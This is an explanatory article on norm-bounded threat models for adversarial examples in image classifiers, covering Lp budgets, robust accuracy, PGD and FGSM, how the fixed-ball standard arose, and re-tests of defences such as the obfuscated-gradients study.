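# Norm-bounded threat models and how robustness claims are stated

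## What a norm-bounded robustness claim says

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases the input is a photograph, and people can't tell the altered copy from the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made Inception v3, an image-recognition network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Random noise of the same size is far less damaging because random changes tend to cancel out in the network's arithmetic, whereas an attacker picks changes that all push the same way (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014).

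Since about 2018, researchers who build classifiers to withstand such attacks have mostly reported results in the form "X% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, L-infinity, epsilon 8/255, white-box". Every term affects what the number means.

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, with a test set of 10,000 images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for automated robustness testing, took ten models from a public leaderboard with robust accuracy scores between 43.21% and 70.69%. Clean accuracy, the score on unaltered images, is much higher. On the same dataset and with the same limit on changes, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a different selection of robust models with 27–64% robust accuracy and 82–94% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker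 can always leave an image unchanged.

The rest of the line describes the attacker. Security researchers call this description a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They regard it as what makes a claim falsifiable. If a defender claims that a model resists L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack must stay within 1.5 to refute the claim. Breaking the same model with another kind of change is useful research, but the claim doesn't cover such changes.

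Robustness claims usually leave the attacker's goal unstated, and the default is any wrong answer (an "untargeted" attack). In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "airliner" for a picture of a pig. A model that resists only targeted attacks is less robust. "White-box" means the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture, its parameters and how any defence works. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows its design. They let a defender keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. A model that resists attackers with full knowledge also resists those with less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

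### Norms, balls and budgets

"L-infinity, epsilon 8/255" sets out the attacker's capabilities. A computer holds a picture as a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so a change to the picture is a list of differences d = (d₁, …, dₙ). An Lp norm turns that list into a single size:

- L1 is the sum of the absolute differences, |d₁| + … + |dₙ|.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(d₁² + … + dₙ²).
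- L-infinity is the largest absolute difference in the list.
- L0 is the number of entries that are not zero.

The first three belong to one family, ‖d‖ₚ = (Σ|dᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with L-infinity as the limit as p goes to infinity. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every difference would double a norm but doesn't change the count. The usage of L0 also varies. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change counts once.

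The norm ball is the set of all inputs whose distance from the original, in the chosen norm, is at most epsilon, the perturbation budget. For L-infinity, the ball is a box in which each colour value can vary independently by up to epsilon. The perturbed input must also be a valid image. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, include this requirement in their definition by keeping only the part of the ball inside the valid pixel range, so a value of 250 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can rise by at most 5.

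On that scale, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move up or down by 8 levels, about 3% of the range. (Some papers write this as "epsilon = 8".) The size of the budget is a convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard, uses budgets that were already common in the literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball: 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for L-infinity on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Testing robustness at much larger budgets is meaningless. Carlini and colleagues point out that an L-infinity budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, lets an attacker turn any picture into a uniform grey, and that noise of size 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

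### A worked example, and the effect of dimension

The choice of norm matters even for a simple classifier. For example, a classifier might compute a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights w = (1, −2, 0.5) and no constant term, and output "positive" when the sum is above zero. The input x = (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), whose correct class is positive, has a score of 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the classifier labels it correctly.

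An L-infinity attacker may change every input by up to epsilon. To lower the score the most, the attacker subtracts epsilon from each input with a positive weight and adds epsilon to each input with a negative weight. This reduces the score by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights (3.5 here). With a budget of 0.1, the score drops to 0.25 and the classifier is still correct. With a budget of 0.2, the inputs become (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), the score drops to −0.1, and the classifier is wrong.

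An L2 attacker with the same limit of 0.2 cannot move all three inputs by 0.2, because that change would have length 0.35. The most damaging change of length 0.2 points directly against the weights and lowers the score by 0.2 times their Euclidean length, 2.29, or about 0.46, which is not enough to change the answer. An L1 attacker does the most damage by putting the whole change into the input whose weight is largest in absolute value. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the general formulas for the distance from an input to a linear boundary in each norm, and the last column below is calculated from them.

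| Norm | Largest drop in score at budget 0.2 | Remaining score | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| L2 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| L1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

So "robust at 0.2" is true of this classifier in two norms and false in the third, for the same input.

The differences are modest with three inputs but large for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If every value moves by 8/255, the L2 length of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, roughly three and a half times the customary L2 budget of 0.5. An L2 budget of 0.5, however, allows an attacker to move a single colour value by half its range, about sixteen times what the L-infinity budget permits, so neither ball contains the other. A model with a perfect L-infinity guarantee at 8/255 would inherit an L2 guarantee only up to 8/255, or about 0.03,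 a small fraction of the customary 0.5.

An L1 budget limits the total change summed over all colour values. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses budgets of 2 and 4 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. A budget of 4 lets an attack move four colour values across their whole range or change hundreds of them slightly. The paper's experiments also cap how far any single value may move, with caps ranging from the full range down to 2/255.

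Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples in general, as many changes too small to see adding up to a large change in the output. If n weights have an average absolute value of m, an L-infinity change of epsilon can shift a linear score by epsilon × m × n. This shift grows with n even though no single input changes by more than epsilon. With an average absolute weight of only 0.01, an epsilon of 8/255 across 3,072 input values can shift the score by 0.96.

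### The loss in the formula and the accuracy in the table

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the goal of robust training the form that much later work uses. They asked for a model f that makes the following quantity small:

worst-case risk = E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + d), y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The loss L measures how bad the model's answer is when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which rises as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. The maximum picks the change d within the budget that raises the loss most, and E averages that worst-case loss over images and labels drawn from the data.

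Papers use different terms for this quantity. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues call it adversarial risk. They reserve "worst-case risk" for a much more severe measure, the highest loss on any input the data distribution could produce, and treat adversarial risk, which is an average, as a workable substitute for it.

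Results tables rarely show the risk itself and usually report robust accuracy instead. If the loss in the formula is replaced with 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the average becomes the share of images that some allowed change can make the model misclassify. Robust accuracy is the remaining share. Attack programs cannot maximize this 0-or-1 loss directly because it gives them no gradient to follow, so they maximize the cross-entropy, which does not always produce an error. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives an example with three classes in which the change with the highest loss leaves the answer correct. For instance, one change might bring the model's probabilities to 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of the others, while a different change brings them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The first change has the higher loss, but only the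 second causes an error.

Both quantities are worst-case over changes and average over data. Researchers use the worst case because random sampling misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. A true robust accuracy of 60% on the CIFAR-10 test set means that for 6,000 images no allowed change produces an error, and that for the other 4,000 at least one does (or the model was wrong to begin with). Because this figure is an average over the test set, it guarantees nothing about any particular new image. Even a mathematical proof of robustness, as Carlini and colleagues stress, normally covers only a specific list of examples.

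### Upper bounds, lower bounds and attack effort

Nobody can check every picture in the ball. The ball around one CIFAR-10 image holds up to about 10^3,780 distinct digital pictures, because each of the image's 3,072 values has up to 17 permitted levels. Croce and colleagues cite results that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known. Evaluators instead bound robust accuracy from above or below.

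An attack searches the ball for an input that the model gets wrong. If it finds one, the model is not robust on that image. Otherwise, the evaluator counts the image as correct, though a better search might have found an error. Accuracy under a real attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof shows that the model answers correctly everywhere in the ball. It is a lower bound because an image without a proof may still be safe.

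The upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy occasionally meet. Tjeng and colleagues tested a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the samples and certified the rest, so the robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. For larger networks the gap is often wide. RobustBench reports only upper bounds, on the grounds that certified lower bounds are often far below a model's real robustness, especially when the model was not trained for certification.

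Uesato and colleagues described a drawback of relying on an upper bound. Ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate that may be too high or too low, and more test images make it more accurate. Measured adversarial risk errs only by being too low, which makes the model look more robust than it is. A stronger attack can reduce this error, but more images can't.

Epsilon alone does not describe an evaluation, because it limits the size of the perturbation but not the number of steps, restarts or queries the attacker uses. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, re-tested a defence that trains a network to give similar raw outputs for an image and its attacked copy. Its proposers had claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted attacks at 16/255. The re-test used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that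 repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the ball whenever it leaves. With the budget still at 16/255, raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly, and a new implementation running for up to 1,000 steps lowered it to 0.6%. The proposers accepted the result but replied that their own figure came from other models, which they had not released, so the fall from 27.9% to 0.6% may not describe a single network, though the effect of going from 20 steps to 100 does not depend on that dispute.

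Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should not simply limit the attacker to, say, 20 steps, because hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves. With a perturbation bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, while attacks that can only query the model may need more than 100,000 queries.

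Current papers usually give these details. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a new defence, states the 8/255 budget and a step size of a tenth of epsilon. It gives results for PGD with 20 and 100 steps and for AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. It also reports a combined score, which counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every one of several attacks. This is stricter than scoring each attack separately, because two attacks that each cause errors on a different tenth of the images together cause errors on a fifth.

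### How far, instead of how many

An evaluator can also measure the smallest change that fools the model on each image and report the mean or median, instead of fixing a budget and counting the images the model still classifies correctly. The mean is E over (x, y) of [ min ‖x′ − x‖ such that f(x′) ≠ y ]. Carlini and Wagner's attacks search for the nearest misclassified image. The distance such an attack finds is again an upper bound on the minimum, because a nearer misclassified image may exist. Tjeng and colleagues note that a program that can determine whether a model is robust at any fixed budget can also find the smallest successful change by binary search.

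Robust accuracy at a fixed budget and mean distance to failure can rank models differently. Suppose half the images fail for model A at an L-infinity distance of 0.02 and the other half only at 0.20, while every image fails for model B at 0.04. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, B has 100% robust accuracy and A has 50%, but A has the larger mean distance, 0.11 against 0.04. Accuracy at a fixed budget doesn't show how narrowly an image passed or failed, and a mean distance can hide a large group of fragile images when a few others are very robust.

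Göpfert and colleagues proposed reporting a robustness curve, which shows the share of data on which an attacker can cause an error as a function of epsilon. At epsilon zero, the curve gives the ordinary error rate. The usual claim is a single point on this curve, and the mean smallest distance to an error is the area between the curve and the 100% line. Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring such a curve to check the attack itself. Accuracy must never rise as epsilon grows, and it must be no better than guessing by an L-infinity epsilon of 0.5. If either condition fails, the attack is faulty.

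Accuracy can fall steeply beyond the customary budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one network design trained against PGD had AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. These figures show how a training recipe performs as the budget grows, and a single trained network may follow a different curve.

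A curve still depends on the norm. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve sideways, because the distances in the table above have the same ratio for every input. Göpfert and colleagues show that this no longer holds when the boundary is curved. They placed points at the same L2 distance from a parabola, so the L2 curve jumps from zero to one at a single budget. The L1 and L-infinity curves for the same points rise in steps, and no conversion factor turns any of the three curves into another.

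## How the fixed ball became the standard, 2013 to 2018

The first paper to describe adversarial images of this kind measured how far an image had to move before the network misclassified it, without setting a budget in advance. By 2018, many papers instead reported accuracy at a fixed budget. The change came in steps, each of which altered what researchers could claim about robustness.

### From a distance to an error rate

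Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the attack as a search for the nearest image to which a network gives a chosen wrong label t:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂ such that f(x′) = t and every pixel of x′ is in the valid range

Because optimization programs handle the condition on the label badly, the team minimized a weighted sum of the squared distance and the network's loss on the wrong label, and searched for the weight that gave the closest adversarial image. They measured a network's weakness by the average distortion needed to reduce its accuracy to zero. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) traces the wide interest in such attacks to these results.

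An attack that stops at the nearest misclassified input produces a fragile adversarial example. Rounding each pixel value to 8 bits is sometimes enough to undo the error, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018).

A group working on malware detection chose a different form in the same year, and fragility was part of the reason. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 paper, dated here by its online copy), pointed out that a defender can stop an attack that only just crosses the decision boundary by moving the threshold slightly. They therefore gave the attacker a maximum distance and asked for the most confident mistake within it:

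minimize g(x) such that d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here x⁰ is the original malicious sample and g is the classifier's score for "malicious". The algorithm steps down the gradient of the score, and whenever the sample moves further than d_max from x⁰, it projects the sample back onto the edge of the permitted region. PGD has the same basic structure.

Biggio and colleagues' main experiment concerned malicious PDF files. The classifiers counted keywords in each file, and the limit, d_max, was the number of keywords an attacker could add. The attacker could not remove any, because deleting an embedded object can easily corrupt the file. Biggio and colleagues said that the choice of distance depends on the application and should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. For spam, they suggested the number of words a spammer can alter before the message loses its meaning.

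"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" (2013) plotted the share of malicious files that got past each classifier as d_max, the maximum number of additions to a file, rose from 0 to 50. Linear classifiers missed almost all of the files after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks looked much more robust, but mainly because their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, which left the attack with no gradient to follow. Adding a term that pulled samples towards known legitimate files allowed the attack to make progress again. Researchers now call a defence gradient masking if it hides or spoils gradients in this way, so that gradient attacks fail although adversarial inputs still exist.

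Goodfellow and colleagues brought the fixed limit to images in 2014 and reported an error rate. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves every input value by exactly epsilon in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

With an epsilon of 0.25, FGSM made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of MNIST digits and a deeper network misclassify 89.4%. With an epsilon of 0.1, it made another network misclassify 87.15% of images from a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10. FGSM moves every image the same distance, so its results are naturally reported as an error rate, whereas a search for the nearest error produces a distance.

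FGSM was also fast enough to use during training. Training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images reduced the error rate on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Like a modern robustness claim, this result gives a rate at a stated budget, but it covers only the one image in each ball that FGSM produces.

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner went back to measuring distances when they tested defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the probabilities a first network outputs. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's short first reply, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), reported successful targeted attacks on 96.4% of images, with an average of 4.7% of the pixels changed. Both figures were results of the attack rather than limits set beforehand.

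Their longer paper gave a separate attack for each of L0, L2 and L-infinity. An attack counted as successful if it produced the target label, however large the change to the image. All three succeeded on every image, so only the mean distance from the original image could show whether distillation helped. On CIFAR-10, with randomly chosen target classes, distillation raised the mean L2 distance from 0.33 to 0.60 and the mean L-infinity distance from 0.013 to 0.023. Both L-infinity means, about 3/255 and 6/255, are below the 8/255 radius that later became customary, so a test at that radius alone would probably have shown little of the difference.

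FGSM takes a fixed epsilon, so to compare it with their own attacks, Carlini and Wagner had to search for the smallest epsilon at which it worked. They also found L-infinity hard to minimize. The norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks one change while another grows, then the reverse happens, and it makes little progress. They instead penalized every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth after each success. A fixed budget avoids this difficulty, because an attack only has to clip each value to within epsilon of the original. This practical advantage of the fixed L-infinity ball doesn't depend on any argument about what people can see.

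### Contest rules

A contest between attackers and defenders needs a limit that a program can enforce, since an attacker without one could submit blank images. Google Brain organized such a contest for NIPS 2017, a major machine learning conference. Kurakin and colleagues, who ran it and took part in it, argued that researchers who test their own defences may miss attacks they did not anticipate, and that independent teams with an incentive to win would provide a more realistic test, though a less conclusive one than a proof.

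The organizers divided the images into batches of 100. For each batch they drew an L-infinity budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, passed it to the attack programs, and projected the returned images into the corresponding ball. Each program had 500 seconds per batch. The rules thus limited perturbation size and running time separately. Attackers could neither inspect nor query the defences their images had to fool.

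The final round had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The organizers ranked the defences by their average accuracy over all the attacks, and afterwards computed each defence's accuracy against the attack that lowered its accuracy most.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (winner) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
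| Rafael Moraes (best worst-case score) | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organizers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning entry used a neural network to remove adversarial noise before classification. Kurakin and colleagues observed that such defences can work when attackers don't know about them and fail when attackers do. The contest therefore adopted the fixed ball without the worst-case interpretation now attached to it. Even the last column is a milder test than a combined score over all the attacks, because it uses the same attack on every image.

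*CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on adversarial images that carry over from one model to another, describes contest rules with the same range of 4 to 16 levels and the same 500 seconds. According to the paper, the limit on size was meant to keep the distortions visually imperceptible.

The older form remained in use. The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions, scored each defence by the smallest change that made it fail, much as Szegedy and colleagues had measured robustness in 2013. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the winning entry, which beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance.

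### Naming the permitted set first

Mądry and colleagues began their 2017 paper with a complaint about earlier defences. Those defences resisted particular attacks, but nobody could tell whether an attack had found the worst input, or whether a defence ruled out any well-defined class of attacks. They proposed to work in the opposite order. A researcher first names the set S of changes that the attacker may make, then derives from it the quantity that training should minimize:

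min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the rest is the familiar worst-case risk, with S in place of the norm ball. The inner maximization is the attacker's task, and the outer minimization is the task of training.

Earlier methods can then be seen as rough ways of solving the same formula. FGSM tries to solve the inner problem in a single step, and training on FGSM images solves the outer problem using that rough answer. In the experiments, networks trained on FGSM images at large budgets learned to handle the narrow range of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. A low error rate against FGSM, such as the 17.9% from 2014, could therefore be very weak evidence of robustness in the rest of the ball.

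The min-max idea was old. Mądry and colleagues trace it to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s, and Biggio and colleagues mention earlier uses in machine learning security. Two earlier papers had applied versions of it to neural networks, but they treated the inner problem as too hard and used one-step attacks instead. The new claim was that the inner problem is tractable in practice.

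Their method for the inner problem was PGD, which repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π moves the result to the nearest point in the permitted set. For example, a colour value of 100 with a budget of 8 must stay between 92 and 108. If PGD starts it at 105 and takes steps of 2, and the gradient keeps pointing towards higher values, it goes to 107, then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. PGD updates every colour value in the image this way at the same time.

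Kurakin and colleagues found the attack's name, projected gradient descent, confusing because it also refers to a general optimization method. The attack differs from the older Basic Iterative Method only in starting from a random point in the ball.

Training runs PGD on each batch of images, replaces the originals with the altered images, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure because it implies that the gradient at the solution of the inner problem also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact solution. Neither condition holds for real networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, so they relied on observing that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

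### The guarantee and the evidence

If the true maximum of the loss in the formula is small for an image, then by definition no permitted change fools the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. But PGD, like any attack, can miss the maximum.

The case for trusting PGD was experimental. For each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, the team ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball until the loss levelled off. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained against PGD. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees, so the loss seemed to have many separate peaks of similar height.

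From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find a much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist all such "first-order" attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a system need only be secure against opponents with limited computing power.

The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the starting point matters little. All 100,000 runs used the same search method, so their agreement can't show what a different kind of search would find, and the team conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. As further evidence, they tested the trained networks with other attacks, including one that used Carlini and Wagner's loss function, but that attack also searched with PGD, so it was not an entirely independent check. The comparison with cryptography is loose, since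 the paper defines its limited attacker by the information the attacker uses and has no theory of how hard the search is.

These are the main white-box results for the trained networks:

| Attack | MNIST, epsilon 0.3 | CIFAR-10, epsilon 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% | – |
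| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

A stronger attack within the same ball lowered MNIST accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. Going from one start to twenty, with 40 steps each, reduced it by 2.8 percentage points. For that share of the test images, a single run had missed an error that another start exposed. Different starts may still reach loss peaks of similar height, but similar losses don't guarantee similar accuracy, because a small difference in loss can decide whether a borderline image counts as correct.

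The team trained the CIFAR-10 network against 7-step PGD, and a 20-step attack lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points more than a 7-step attack did. They reported that other attack settings made no significant difference. They called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

Robust training lowered accuracy on clean images. The same wide CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, about eight points more than the robust version. Robust training also needed large networks. Small MNIST networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

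Measured accuracy also depended on what the attacker was assumed to know. When the attacker built the adversarial images on a separately trained copy of the network (a transfer attack), the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 45.8% when the attacker had full access. The corresponding MNIST figures were 95.7% and 89.3%. Reporting only the transfer results could have made both networks look much more robust.

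Mądry and colleagues also published their code and invited other researchers to attack both networks in public challenges, one for each dataset. They hoped to measure robustness more accurately and perhaps prompt new attack methods. Anyone who found additional errors within 0.3 or 8/255 would lower the published figure. Other researchers later re-tested the CIFAR-10 model inside the same ball.

### Where 0.3 and 8/255 came from

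The 2014 paper made two arguments about the size of perturbations, and neither leads to the budgets that became standard. In the first, Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned from sensor precision. An ordinary 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its answer in response to smaller differences. Their ImageNet example used an epsilon of 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers. A budget of 8/255 is eight times the precision limit, and a budget of 0.25 is about 64 times.

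"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies its MNIST limit of 0.25 in a footnote. It argues that the digits consist almost entirely of ink and background, so a classifier should cope with perturbations within a range of width 0.5, and that people can read such images without difficulty. Changes of up to 0.25 in either direction span exactly that range. The limit of 0.3 in the 2017 paper "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" gives a slightly wider range of 0.6.

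The larger value, 0.3, is still easy to defend because it leaves the digits legible. With background at 0 and ink at 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can bring them no closer than 0.3 and 0.7. A budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn the whole image a uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues made this point against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. But the argument only rules out budgets of 0.5 and above, and doesn't favour 0.3 over 0.2 or 0.4. The choice affects the result considerably, because their MNIST network's accuracy drops sharply just beyond the 0.3 it was trained on.

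The origin of 8/255 is even less clear. The CIFAR-10 epsilon of 0.1 from 2014 applied to preprocessed data, so it does not translate directly into pixel levels. The NIPS 2017 contest included 8/255 as one of four budgets, but its images were larger, ImageNet-style photographs, and imperceptibility was the reason for the whole range from 4/255 to 16/255. The main text of the 2017 paper uses 0.3 and 8/255 as experimental settings but gives no reason for their size.

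None of these papers justifies 0.3 or 8/255 in particular. RobustBench later used 8/255 because it was common practice and leaves the true label unchanged, but neither reason explains why a defence should hold at 8 levels and not at 6 or 12.

### Early reservations

Several of the people who built the standard doubted that the ball was the right set. Mądry and colleagues wanted S, the set of allowed perturbations, to capture perceptual similarity between images. They adopted the L-infinity ball as a natural notion of similarity that others had recently studied, and called more comprehensive notions an important direction for future research. A year earlier, Carlini and Wagner had written that no distance perfectly measures what people perceive as similar, and had declined to say which one was best. The min-max formulation in principle allows any set S, though PGD requires one that is easy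 to project onto.

Kurakin and colleagues raised a different problem, which is that training against adversarial examples tends to fit the region the examples came from. A model that resists small changes across the whole image may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to background pixels, even if people can classify the new images easily.

In July 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, raised a broader objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They said many researchers assumed that an attacker must be stealthy, and then used a norm as a stand-in for what people would notice. They directed the criticism at work that claimed a security purpose, and accepted that there are other good reasons to study small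 perturbations.

In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues were testing the explanation that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. They counted the success of FGSM, which needs little computation, as evidence for it. They based their limits on perturbation size on the precision of sensors and the legibility of digits, not on a study of what an attacker would want or be able to do. A simplified problem was enough to test their explanation. Papers that presented robustness inside the ball as security also needed to argue that real attackers face a similar limit.

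## Re-testing defences within their own stated limits

A reader can sometimes refute a robustness claim without running the model. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues did this with a result from *Understanding Adversarial Training* by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), which they cited as 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, so an attacker can turn every test picture into the same grey image. A classifier gives that image one label, which can be right for only one class. With ten classes of equal size, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 or more is therefore at most 10%.

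Shaham and colleagues measured accuracy against FGSM, which moves every pixel by the full epsilon and so never produces the grey image. Their 70% figure may be correct for the images FGSM produces, and they concluded only that new adversarial examples had become harder to generate. The refutation applies to the figure if it is read as a claim about every image in the epsilon ball. The refutation also depends on the pixel scale, and the paper describes its CIFAR-10 images as pre-processed without giving their range.

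Another result in the same paper is harder to challenge because it covers only a fixed set of images. The team collected 1,203 adversarial digits that fooled an ordinary network, and their best robust network classified 79.96% of them correctly. Anyone with the digits and the network can check that number, but a better attack can't contradict it. An accuracy figure for a norm ball, however, covers every image inside the ball, including images nobody has generated yet, so outsiders can search for exceptions.

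### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested defences on a larger scale. They examined the nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They excluded two papers with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers without access to the model. One of the nine proposed a method for detecting adversarial images that was not intended as a defence. They attacked each method under the limit stated in its own paper. They noted that finding adversarial images outside a stated limit is often easy, but that a success inside it shows the original evaluation was inadequate.

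Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's name for gradient masking that follows from how someone designed the defence. (A network can also pick up masking during training.)

In some defences the gradient was missing or wrong, which the paper calls a shattered gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero, but raising it to 0.71 changes the row to 1111111000. Other defences had stochastic gradients because they used randomness. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients occurred in defences that ran a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in. PixelDefend, which uses a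 generative model to clean up an image before classification, had this problem.

The remedies were fairly simple. When a step had no useful gradient, the attackers ran the defence unchanged but used a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient. When a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over more random choices as "computationally impossible", but the attackers carried one out.

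The table gives some of the results. A budget of 0.031 is about 8/255. "Adversarial training" refers to the PGD-based method of Mądry and colleagues.

| Defence | Dataset and L-infinity budget | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
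| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |

Athalye and colleagues report that their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. They count a defence as completely broken even if it keeps a little accuracy, such as PixelDefend's 9%, which is about what guessing would score. They partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with a close match from a generative network and kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

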